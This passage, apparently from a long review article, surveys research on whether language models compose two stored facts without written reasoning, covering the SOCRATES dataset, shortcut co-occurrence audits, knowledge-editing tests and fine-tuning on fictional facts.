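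Both hops succeeded together more often than the 25% expected by chance. When the relation was replaced, the rate rose from 38% in the 7B model to 43% in the 70B model, but it did not rise similarly when the song was replaced. The averages also hide large differences between types. For "president of anthem's country" (the leader of the country with a given anthem), the second-hop test succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases at every model size. The bridge in that type is a country, but "founder of person's undergraduate university", whose bridge is a university, did about as well.

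### What the difference between the hops means

Yang and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's compositionality gap may have stayed flat because the second hop does not improve with model size. This explanation fits both results, but they measured the hops less directly than the terms "first hop" and "second hop" suggest.

The first-hop test includes every prompt, whether or not the model knows who sang the song. Larger models may therefore recall more bridges partly because they have learned more singers. The second-hop test also includes facts the model does not know, and it measures whether a small nudge helps rather than how often the model answers correctly. A model that already makes full use of the bridge might gain nothing from a nudge. Yang and colleagues tested one layer at a time and say their results may be a lower bound. The evidence that larger Llama 2 models identify more bridges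 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are no better at using them.

Some prompts also allow obvious shortcuts. Yang and colleagues excluded cases where the head and bridge are the same, but the head and answer can still match. For example, the president of Somalia was born in Somalia, and Vasily Levanov founded the organisation that he leads. The two prompt types in these examples contain only 200 prompts in total, too few to affect the overall results much.

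The gap stayed flat across GPT-3 sizes, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it narrowed with size in two later model families, OLMo 2 and Llama 3. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% in the 1B version to 49% in the 32B version. The improvement shrank at larger sizes, and there was none between the 70B version of Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405B version. Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare titles in their prompts, while Press and colleagues asked full questions, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

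Across 18 tasks, some of them arithmetic or word puzzles, they also found no correlation between the share of examples for which Llama 3 3B solved each individual step and the share for which it also solved the combination. The gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task.

Recent models still show a gap between knowing facts and combining them. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off completed only 37% to 64% of two-hop chains from memory, even though they knew every fact. They completed every chain when the prompt supplied the facts. The models can therefore follow a two-step chain, and the difficulty lies in retrieving and linking facts from memory.

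### How often the celebrity and the answer appear together

Compositional Celebrities rests on the assumption that few texts mention both the celebrity and the final answer. The researchers who built SOCRATES later checked this in version 1.5 of the Dolma corpus and found that the celebrity and answer appeared together at least once for 85.3% of the questions. The share ranged from 20.5% to 100% across categories, so the assumption held reasonably well for some kinds of question and failed completely for others.

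A correct answer therefore may not show composition, because the model may have learned a direct association between Lennon and 44. But finding both in one document is weak evidence that it did. They may appear far apart in a long document, and "44" could be a page number or someone's age. Even when a text does connect them, models often fail to learn facts they have seen only a few times. Dolma is also not GPT-3's training data, so a match there does not show that GPT-3 saw the pair.

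Finding no match would not rule out a shortcut either. A model may guess a person's birth country from the sound of their surname and then recall that country's calling code, giving the right answer without knowing where the person was born.

The audit casts much less doubt on the failures that make up the compositionality gap. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and answers 600 of them correctly, a gap of 40%. If 100 of those answers came from direct associations, the model composed only 500, and the gap without shortcuts would be 50%. Shortcuts to the right answer can therefore only shrink the measured gap. But associations can also mislead, for example when a celebrity is famous in one country but was born in another, so some of the 400 failures may come from a wrong association that overrode a correct chain.

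Shortcuts also poorly explain the flat trend in GPT-3. Larger models tend to memorise more answers, which should have narrowed the gap as size increased. Since the gap did not narrow, memorisation may even have hidden a decline in composition among the questions that each larger model newly qualified for.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* interprets the later evidence as showing that memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success without written reasoning. An experimenter could measure how much by dropping every question whose head and answer appear together, but this would also change the mix of entities. Famous people appear alongside many other entities, so the remaining questions will tend to have more obscure heads. Any fall in accuracy could then come from the loss of shortcuts or from weaker knowledge of the first fact. The SOCRATES questions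 were designed to exclude shortcuts, and the difference between country and year bridges still appears in them.

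## SOCRATES: countries compose well and years do not

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who had earlier built TwoHopFact, introduced the SOCRATES question set (loosely, "shortcut-free latent reasoning") in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025). They designed it so that models should not be able to answer the questions by association. The best models of 2024 composed more than 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Countries and years both appear constantly in text, so the contrast helps to separate kinds of frequency that usually rise together.

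### From Wikidata facts to 7,232 questions

One of the team's example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The head is Johansson, the bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model can answer correctly without retrieving 1984. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States. The United States has also hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, which makes it a good guess for any year.

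The team built the dataset by pairing Wikidata facts that share an entity, such as a person's year of birth and an event of that year. They chose relations whose heads and answers few writers would have reason to mention together. Years suit this purpose because a birth year connects a person to events the person had no part in.

They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from several training corpora for each head and answer, using every combination of the two entities' alternative names. They excluded a question if even one document contained both entities, which would rule out the Johansson question. Many of the matches must have been coincidences, but strict filtering makes sense because a coincidence only removes a usable question, whereas a missed match could leave in a question that a model could answer through a shortcut.

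Closed models such as GPT-4o also learn from text outside these corpora, so for some questions the team also searched Google for the head and answer together. This covers much more of the web but can't rule out a match in private or licensed data.

A question can pass all these searches and still be easy to guess. If most questions of one type had the same answer, a model could score well by always giving that answer. A name can also reveal the answer, as "University of Tokyo" reveals a city. The team removed questions that could be guessed in either way, then dropped the facts that none of the open models knew. This left 7,232 questions of 17 types, where each type is a particular pair of relations.

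### Results for 41 models

Yang and colleagues measured the latent composability of 41 models. Two of the strongest were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both released in mid-2024.

| Bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are close to the year figures because only 166 of the 7,232 questions, or 2.3%, have a country as the bridge. If Claude knew both facts about equally often for every kind of bridge, its successes with countries would contribute about 1.9 points to the overall 8.4%, and the remaining questions would average 6.7%, the same as its year figure. On a set split evenly between country and year bridges, the same model would have scored about 45%. The overall 8% is therefore a poor measure of how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet composes facts, because it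 mostly reflects which questions survived the filters.

The contrast is far too large to be a sampling accident. With at most 166 questions, GPT-4o's country figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the 1.9-point gap between the two models is too small to be informative. This margin is calculated as if the questions were independent, but they are not entirely independent, because several may depend on the same country or the same kind of second fact. The figure may therefore be a less precise guide to other questions about countries than the margin implies.

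When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. The model can therefore interpret the questions and nearly always retrieve the two facts in sequence, but it usually fails when it has to retrieve both in a single forward pass.

### Results since 2024

Both models are now old, and much of the later evidence comes from other question sets. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, built a large set from Wikidata. They kept only questions where the model knew both facts, and used Biran and colleagues' shortened prompts to screen out shortcuts, a weaker test than a document search. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 3,538 of 10,059 such questions in English, a composability of 35%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered 1,700 of 4,101, or 41%.

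Smaller models can do better than this on other questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 213 questions built from facts they had learned in pretraining, and they answered 51% to 54% correctly. Their composability would be somewhat higher, since they knew only 86% to 91% of the second facts. When the bridge was an author, Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 27% correctly.

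The 37% to 64% in *ImplicitHop* also comes from more lightly filtered questions. Its chains link popular entities through 30 relations, such as director, founder and father. The researchers excluded a chain if Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later entity, but they did not search any training corpus. A chain from a film to its director to the director's father can therefore pass the filter even if hundreds of articles name the film and the father together.

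These rates are all several times GPT-4o's 7.6%, although most of the models are not obviously stronger. Some of the difference may come from shortcuts that the lighter filters missed. Much of it probably comes from the questions, because none of these sets relies on years as bridges as much as SOCRATES does.

Newer models also appear to handle numerical bridges much better. Many questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* have a number as the bridge. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, which is 37, so the model has to find the winner for 1937. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the whole set when each question was followed by irrelevant filler text, which gives a model more token positions to compute in, and 46% without it. It could not have reached 60% without using numbers it had only retrieved internally.

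Those questions may be easier than the SOCRATES year questions, because their first facts, such as atomic numbers, are standard reference material and several templates don't involve a year. Still, the near-total failure of 2024 models on year questions looks like a limitation of models of that time, and it may be much smaller in current ones.

### How much the shortcut controls matter

Yang and colleagues also built a version of their dataset without the shortcut controls, and measured composability was about three times as high on it. Taken at face value, this would mean that two in three apparent successes on uncontrolled data come from shortcuts.

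That is probably an overestimate, because the controls also remove many famous heads, and a model might compose facts about those better even without a shortcut. Either way, the threefold difference is larger than the differences between models that researchers usually want to measure.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on questions that ask for the capital of the country containing a given city, and found that 77% of these items looked like memorised shortcuts. This is unsurprising, since travel guides often mention a large city and the national capital together. An experiment that uses such questions to show that models compose well through countries could be measuring ordinary association between the city and the capital.

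Zahedi and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses the bridge. In questions about US states and countries, they could often redirect the answer by replacing the state or country in the model's representation of the city. At the best layers this worked 92% to 98% of the time. But a direct association from the city to the capital starts from the same representation, and the edit may disturb it too, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the two routes.

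This objection applies less to the country result in SOCRATES, because the document search would have excluded a city that appears anywhere alongside its national capital. A person's name remains a weaker cue, since it often suggests a country but gives much less information about a year of birth. This could make the first hop easier for countries than for years, though it would not be a shortcut in the usual sense, because the model would still have to perform the second hop.

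### Comparing models on facts they both know

Yang and colleagues also compared pairs of models using only questions whose facts both models knew. On these questions, GPT-4o's composability was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

So the larger model in each pair composes somewhat better, and not simply because it knows more facts. The gains are small compared with the difference between bridge types, which is nearly 80 points within a single model, and with the effect of chain of thought, which adds about 85 points for GPT-4o.

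The 6.7-point gap may still be large in relative terms, since GPT-4o's composability over all the questions is only 7.6%. If its rate on the shared facts was similar, GPT-4o mini hardly composed anything there. Most of the gap must come from bridges other than countries, unless the shared questions included a much higher proportion of countries. The country group contains only 2.3% of all the questions, so even a rise from 0% to 100% on those would add only 2.3 points to the overall figure.

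It is less clear that size caused the improvement. OpenAI and Google have not published these models' sizes or training data. GPT-4o may also recall with near certainty a birth year that GPT-4o mini only just gets right. Its advantage in composition would then come from having learned the single facts better. Matching the models on their confidence in each fact, as well as on correctness, would help separate these explanations.

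### When composition appears during training

Yang and colleagues also used OLMo checkpoints to follow how the ability emerges during pretraining. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model knew each single fact and whether it could answer the two-hop question. Of the 110 cases they followed, the model came to answer 13 correctly, 12 of them after it had learned both facts.

This is the order to expect if the model combines the facts. A model that had memorised an association between head and answer could answer the combined question before it learned one or both of the two facts. As a rough benchmark, if the three abilities (the first fact, the second fact and the combined question) emerged in random order, the combined question would come last a third of the time, and the chance of it coming last in at least 12 of 13 cases would be about 1 in 59,000.

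Comparing the results with random order makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two-hop questions are longer and more awkwardly worded than single-hop ones, so a model might learn to answer them later even if it relied on associations. The order is therefore good evidence against the simplest memorisation story, but weaker evidence that all 12 successes involved real composition. In this model, learning both facts seems close to necessary for composition, but it is clearly not sufficient, since 97 cases never succeeded.

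Frequency probably affects when a model can first answer a two-hop question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six OLMo checkpoints and found that models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training data. This relationship was present early in training and grew stronger. A model usually has to learn both facts before it can answer the two-hop question, so the rarer fact should determine the earliest point at which it can.

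To test whether frequency still matters after the model has learned both facts, one could measure how long the model then takes to combine them and check whether the delay is shorter for frequent facts. Thirteen successes are far too few to do this well.

### Why years fail even though they are common

The raw frequency of the bridge entity cannot fully explain how well GPT-4o composes facts. The model composed fewer than 6% of the known facts that ran through a year, even though years are mentioned often. The string "1984" appears in news reports, copyright notices, reference lists and biographies. It is far more common than the name of nearly any author, and probably more common than the names of many small countries. If frequency mattered most, years should compose about as well as countries.

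The other kinds of frequency may still help explain the contrast. The table below compares a country with a year, but its entries are informed guesses because the question set includes no such counts.

| Kind of frequency | A country such as France | A year such as 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the bridge | Very many | Very many |
| Repetition of the first fact | High, because texts keep mentioning where people come from | Lower, because a text usually gives a birth year once |
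| Repetition of the second fact | High for a capital or a currency | Varies, and low for most events of that year |
| Use of the second fact within longer chains | Probably common | Probably rare |

The row about the first fact may matter because a writer who calls someone "the French actress" incidentally repeats the link between her and France. Over many texts, the country may become part of what a model retrieves as soon as it reads the name. The early layers would then have completed most of the first hop before the model used the rest of the question. Zahedi and colleagues similarly found that a city's state or country was readable at the city's name from as early as layer 7 of Gemma's 34. If a birth year takes longer to retrieve, fewer layers remain for the second hop.

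Yang and colleagues found that models formed a readable internal representation of the bridge entity more often for the types of question they composed well. This supports the idea that the first hop is part of the problem, but it is only a correlation, and chance appearances of country names in the decoded output may inflate it.

Shi provides more direct evidence, though not about years. Shi recorded a model's representation of an entity in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan", then copied it to the place in a two-hop question where the model should have worked out the bridge. With the copied representation, three unmodified models gave the right final answer 57% to 68% of the time. They were right 43% to 51% of the time on questions worded the same way when they had to find the bridge themselves, though the comparison is approximate because the bridge entities were different.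 Copying helped only in the early to middle layers. A better representation of the bridge, available early enough, therefore fixes some failures, but many remain even when the model is effectively given the bridge.

The remaining failures could come from the second hop, where the last row of the table applies. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may learn facts about countries as part of a composition more often than facts about years. A text might mention a foreign player's national anthem or the currency a traveller will need at a destination without naming the country. Texts rarely refer to the Nobel laureate of the year an unrelated person was born. Yang and colleagues did not count such texts, so this explanation is speculation.

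Experiments with artificial training data make the suggestion more plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that composition failed when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar dependence using biographies of invented people. They leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary text have the same effect.

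Models can also reuse facts about countries more often during training. There are only about 200 countries, and each has one capital and usually one currency. A model that learns to get from France to Paris when the question doesn't name France can use that step for every person, company or river associated with France. When the intermediate answer is a year, the second fact may be useful for almost nothing else in the training data.

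### Other differences between countries and years

Country and birth-year bridges differ in more than frequency, and with natural facts nobody can change one property of a bridge while holding the others fixed. For example, a country is easier to guess than a birth year. There are about 200 countries and a similar number of birth years in the past two centuries, but a few countries account for a large share of well-documented people, while people are spread more evenly across birth years. A model can also rule out most countries from a person's name or occupation.

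Approximate knowledge is also less useful for years. A rough estimate that someone was born in the mid-1980s is enough for a model to discuss the person's generation or early career. Finding who won a prize in that person's birth year requires the exact year, because 1984 and 1985 lead to unrelated people. France and Belgium are also similar in some respects, but texts contain many more cues that distinguish them.

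Texts present a capital or a currency as a property of a country, whereas the host of the Olympics is a property of an event, and the year is usually a detail of that event. To answer a SOCRATES year question, the model has to start from the year and find the event. Requiring the model to answer both single-hop questions correctly partly controls for this, because the single-hop question about the event also starts from the year. But that question gives the year in the prompt, while in the two-hop question the model has to retrieve the year first.

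This fits the mismatch between outputs and inputs that *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes. Models often write years as answers, but training puts less pressure on them to use an unwritten year to look up another fact.

Tokenisation may also contribute to the difference between countries and years. GPT-4o's tokeniser divides numbers into groups of at most three digits, so it represents "1984" as two tokens. When GPT-4o answers a single-hop question about a birth year, it can work out the first three digits in one forward pass and the last digit in the next. A two-hop question requires the whole year before the model writes anything. GPT-4o can therefore be counted as knowing a birth year even if it can't produce the whole year in a single forward pass. The names of large countries are usually a single token, so they avoid this problem.

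A comparison across languages avoids some of these problems because it keeps the facts and relations fixed while changing how much relevant text the model was trained on. Kim and colleagues asked their questions in five languages but kept the head's name in English. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained mainly on English, passed the knowledge and shortcut checks on 10,059 questions in English and 7,106 in Korean. Its composability was nearly the same in both, 35.2% and 34.7%. Less training text in a language seems to have reduced what the model could recall in it without making the recalled facts harder to combine.

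Qwen 2.5 72B was less stable across languages. It composed 41% of questions in English, 30% in Chinese and 25% in Spanish, although its training included a lot of Chinese. The questions also differ between languages, since a question counts only if the model can recall its facts in that language. A fact that a model can recall in Korean may have appeared unusually often in its English training data. So the comparison gives little support to the idea that more text in a language means better composition, but it can't rule out an effect of how often each fact appeared in training.

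A more direct test would compare bridge entities of the same type. If frequency helps, the model should answer questions through France more accurately than questions through Tuvalu when the relations are the same and it knows all the facts. It should also do better on questions through years with many well-documented events than through years with few. The 166 country questions are too few for this test, especially since splitting them by frequency would leave only a handful about the least-mentioned countries.

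### The entities that the filters removed

The filters also limit what SOCRATES can show about rare entities. They removed questions with facts that no open model knew, which was reasonable for a study of composition because a model cannot combine facts it lacks. These questions had the rarest facts, some of which the large closed models may have known. If those models compose their rarest facts badly, their measured composability is higher than it would be across all the facts they know.

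The search for co-occurring names removed famous head entities. It affected country questions more, because someone from France is likely to appear in a document with Paris or the euro. This may be why so few country questions survived. The remaining questions must involve people or things known well enough for an open model to have learned the first fact, but that never appear in the same document as an answer closely tied to their country.

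The 80% figure for countries therefore comes from pairing moderately obscure heads with some of the most frequently mentioned bridges in the training data. This suggests that composition does not require a famous head, at least when the bridge is a country. It is much weaker evidence about obscure bridges, such as a little-known singer who links a song to a spouse. Such a singer is mentioned less often than a year, and facts about the singer are repeated less often than facts about a country.

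## Rare-entity question sets and edited facts

SOCRATES contains little about obscure bridge entities, so evidence on them must come from other question sets. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17,887 questions of one to four hops by the share of their facts that are popular. It measures a fact's popularity by how often a program extracted that fact from Wikipedia's sentences. This count is close to the fact's frequency, though only in Wikipedia.

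In the basic test, models had no documents to consult and were not told to reason in writing. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, so a model would not have been penalized for naming the bridge entity first.

| Share of popular facts | Hops | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mixed | 89% | 90% | 76% |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
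| Half | 2 or 4 | 88% | 69% | 55% |
| One-third | 3 | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| One-quarter | 4 | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| None | Mixed | 63% | 55% | 38% |

Accuracy is highest when every fact is popular, but it doesn't fall steadily as fewer facts are popular. On three-hop questions, all 22 models did far worse with two popular facts than with one. Popularity can hardly be the cause, so the groups must differ in other ways, perhaps in their relations. Accuracy rises again in the last row, probably because of single-hop questions.

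GPT-4o's 88% in the "half" row is also far above its 7.6% on SOCRATES, probably because MINTQA's questions are much easier to guess. The answers to its 4,428 two-hop questions use only 420 different words, compared with 3,398 for the 5,894 single-hop questions, and many concern countries. MINTQA excludes chains that Wikidata also links directly, but unlike Yang and colleagues, He and colleagues did not search training documents for the head and answer together.

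### Missing facts and failed composition

Rare facts reduce coverage, the share of questions for which a model knows both facts. The drop can be steep because each question needs two facts. For example, if a model knows 90% of popular facts and 50% of rare ones, and knowing one fact in a pair is independent of knowing the other, it knows both facts for 81% of popular pairs but only 25% of rare pairs.

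One of MINTQA's experiments partly separates missing knowledge from failed composition. When the researchers supplied the correct sub-questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 35% to 71%, so the model evidently knew many facts that it had failed to use. But a sub-question such as "What is the highest point in Canada?" names the bridge entity, Canada, so some of the gain must come from questions where the model did not know the first fact.

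Missing knowledge is much easier to see in a companion set that mixes older facts with ones added to Wikidata between 2021 and 2024. GPT-4o answered 21% of the set's single-hop questions. Even with the correct sub-questions, the best of 19 open models reached 24%. Models scored above 90% on both sets when they also received the right passages, so they could usually follow the chain once they had the facts. Ordinary retrieval helped less. With keyword search, Qwen 2.5 72B still became less accurate as the share of unpopular facts rose.

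Language models also struggle with commonsense reasoning about obscure entities. *CommonWhy* (2026) uses the same commonsense rules to generate questions about popular and obscure entities, and reports that every model did worse on the obscure ones. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, made many errors on the 3,300 questions about obscure entities in *CoLoTa* (2025). Neither result isolates the ability to combine facts, since a model may know too little about the entity.

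No published study appears to both group two-hop questions by a count of how often the bridge entity appears in the training data and check that the model knows both facts. Karmim and colleagues checked both facts, but they varied compositional exposure, not how often each entity appeared.

### Editing a fact to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can also change one of a model's stored facts and ask the two-hop question again. Suppose they alter the weights so that the model names David Bowie as the performer of *Imagine*. A model that first recalls the bridge entity, the performer, should now name Iman, who was married to Bowie, as the performer's spouse. If it still answers Yoko Ono, it may be relying on a direct association between the song and Ono, which the edit did not change. *MQuAKE* (2023) made this a standard test, using chains of facts in which an edit should change the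 final answer.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, used 3,000 of these chains, split equally between two, three and four hops. They first counted how often the head and the original answer appear together in Wikipedia. More than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. Twitter and the United States (the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive) had 35,435 matches, while Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump (the head of state of Rivers's country) had none.

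Some of these counts look too high. For example, Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer is based, supposedly appear together 25,834 times. The search may also have matched words such as "Fantasy".

After each edit, the team asked three versions of the multi-hop question. They recorded a shortcut failure when the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly, including the edited ones, but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. This happened for at least one version in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method. Other wrong answers were much more common, at 39% to 58%. Cases where the model gave the old answer to all three versions had a higher average co-occurrence count, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

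The next table compares all cases with those whose head and original answer appear together more than 10 times. ROME edits one MLP layer and MEMIT edits several, while MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

| Model and method | New answer, all | New answer, frequent pairs | Old answer, all | Old answer, frequent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23% | 29% | 19% | 26% |
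| GPT-J, ROME | 9% | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9% | 13% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 20% | 25% | 21% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 12% | 18% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 13% | 17% | 22% | 29% |

(A case counts in a column if at least one of the three versions got that answer, so the same case can appear under both headings.)

After the edits, models gave both the correct new answer and the old answer more often for frequent pairs. This is plausibly because models learn the single facts about popular entities better, which helps them combine those facts, but also see popular heads and answers together more often, which strengthens the shortcut between them.

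However, better knowledge of the single facts could explain much of the rise in both columns. An old answer counts as a shortcut failure only if the model gets all the single facts right, and a correct new answer is hard to reach without knowing those facts. The ratio of old answers to new ones rose with MEND but fell with ROME and MEMIT. The table therefore doesn't show that frequent co-occurrence favours the shortcut over composition.

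The double effect can't be seen in an unedited model, because both routes lead to the same answer. As an invented example, suppose that a model correctly answers 50% of popular questions and 40% of rare ones by composition, and a further 30% and 5% only by a shortcut. Its accuracy is 80% on popular questions and 45% on rare ones, but only 10 points of that 35-point gap come from composition. After a perfect edit, the model would give the new answer to the questions it answers by composition (50% of popular and 40% of rare) and the old answer to those it answers only by a shortcut (30% and 5%).

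Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by switching off the neurons that contributed most to the original multi-hop answer. For frequent pairs in Llama 2, old answers became 7 to 10 points less common. Correct new answers rose by less than 3 points with ROME and MEMIT, and fell slightly with MEND. So blocking the old answer seldom led the model to combine the two facts correctly. It is also unclear whether these neurons belonged to a shortcut, since they may help the model produce the old answer by any route.

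### Edits that fail for other reasons

An edited model can still give the old answer to a two-hop question because it retains the old single fact. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the US president from Obama to Biden. The edited model names Biden when asked directly, but may still name Michelle Obama as the president's wife. If a trace of the old fact caused this, the model is combining two facts correctly but using Obama as the bridge entity, and a shortcut isn't needed to explain the error.

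To measure such traces, they took the model's score for the old object just after the edit and standardised it:

retain score = (score of old object − mean score of all tokens) / standard deviation

In GPT-J edited with ROME, a higher retain score correlated with more old answers and fewer correct new ones, but this doesn't establish causation. The researchers summed the scores of all the edited facts in a chain, so the total partly depends on the number of edits, and chains with more edits may be harder regardless of their scores.

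Popularity may strengthen these traces too. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that popular facts are harder to edit robustly. They also held conversations with Llama 2 7B about 50 successfully edited facts, and in 38% of them the model went back to the original answer. A model could therefore still give the old two-hop answer after a popular fact is edited, even if no text mentions the head and answer together.

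An edited model can also recall a new fact reliably but often fail to use it in a two-hop question. Shi edited models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, and the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. When the edited fact was the first hop, they answered only 30% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the original chains before editing. Many of the errors did not look like shortcuts, because 25% to 56% of the wrong answers with fine-tuning and a related method named the new bridge entity, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

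As in the experiment on unmodified models, Shi then copied the original model's representation of the new bridge into the edited model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the editing method. The second hop still worked, but the edit had not produced a representation of the bridge that it could use.

Training the edit to produce that representation raised accuracy to between 62% and 71% on the three models, above their accuracy on the original chains. CaKE, a 2025 method that trains on reasoning examples written for each edit, reached only 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links success to how similarly training on the edited fact and training on the related fact would change the model's weights.

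A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence than an unchanged one. If the model now answers Iman, it has very probably used the new bridge, because little in its training would have connected her with *Imagine*. An unchanged answer may be due to a faulty edit, so it is weak evidence about how the model handled the question before the edit.

### Popular, random and recent edits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, come closer to comparing popular and obscure entities with both facts known. Their RippleEdits set has three splits:

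- The popular split has 1,000 edits to facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed.
- The random split has 1,000 edits to facts about entities drawn from groups with different numbers of Wikidata statements.
- The recent split has 2,000 facts that Wikidata had only recently added or changed.

The subjects average 7,377 page views a day in the popular split, 68 in the random split and 190 in the recent split.

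The team kept only edits that had worked, and only test questions whose other facts the model could already recall. The share of questions that passed this second check is a rough measure of how many such facts the model could recall. For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, it was 33% in the random split and 71% in the popular one. For the much larger GPT-3, it was 74% and 94%.

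The page views are for the subject of the edited fact, which is the head entity in a first-hop edit and the bridge entity in a second-hop edit. Only second-hop edits therefore allow a comparison between popular and obscure bridges.

| Model and edited hop | Random | Recent | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, first hop | 31% | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, second hop | 50% | 46% | 21% |
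| GPT-3 with the edit in its prompt, first hop | 83% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-3 with the edit in its prompt, second hop | 90% | 91% | 66% |

With second-hop edits, both models did clearly worse when the bridge was popular. This result does not show that models compose natural facts worse through popular bridges, because an edited fact conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model learned more about popular entities. Stronger shortcuts or differences in the relations that each split contains could also produce the drop.

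MEMIT is also poorly suited to second-hop edits because it changes how the model processes the name of the fact's subject. In a second-hop fact, that subject is the bridge, which the two-hop question never names. Shi tested AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same family, and found 46% to 53% accuracy when the edited fact was the first hop but only 2% to 12% when it was the second. This cannot explain GPT-3's drop, though, because GPT-3 had the new fact in its prompt and its weights did not change.

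Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and editing method, covering all their types of test question. The model gave the old answer in 10% to 32% of these failures. More often it declined to answer or produced something unrelated. The editing method also had a large effect. Averaged over the three splits, GPT-2 XL answered 39% of the second-hop questions correctly after edits with MEMIT and 14% after edits with MEND.

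## Fictional facts taught by fine-tuning

An edited fact competes with what the model already knows about the same entity. Invented facts about invented people avoid this problem, and no text in the original training data can have linked their heads to their answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first released in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, last revised in November 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models such facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. The facts had a pretraining frequency of zero, and the experimenters controlled how often they appeared in fine-tuning.

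### Two separately learned fictional facts

The team generated 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this chain is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

To teach the models the task, the training data for 450 chains included the single facts and the two-hop questions, with the two-hop questions answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243 chains, it included only the single facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions were used to test the models. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

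Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the test questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy stayed at chance, close to zero. (If the 243 cities are all different, a guess is right about 0.4% of the time.)

Accuracy can miss partial success, such as ranking the right city second. The team therefore also measured loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. As a chance baseline, they measured the loss again after shuffling the answers among the test questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so these models did not favour the right city even slightly.

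Thirty wordings were enough to teach each single fact, so coverage in this experiment was nearly complete, but composability was about zero. Llama stayed at chance on composition with or without the 450 worked examples.

The facts were new to Llama, but many of the names were ordinary words, such as "Hay" and "Showing", because the team chose names that Llama's tokenizer treats as single tokens. Llama already had representations of these words with other meanings, which may have made them harder to use as names of people and places.

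### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B answered some of the test questions correctly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt supplied both facts, mixed in with 10 unrelated chains.

Neither result shows that the model can combine two facts stored separately. If the facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to look them up there and doesn't have to retrieve either from memory. If they share a training document, "Russ" is already in the context when the model learns to predict "Showing", so training can build a direct association between head and answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest this explanation. SOCRATES was designed to filter out the same kind of head–answer co-occurrence.

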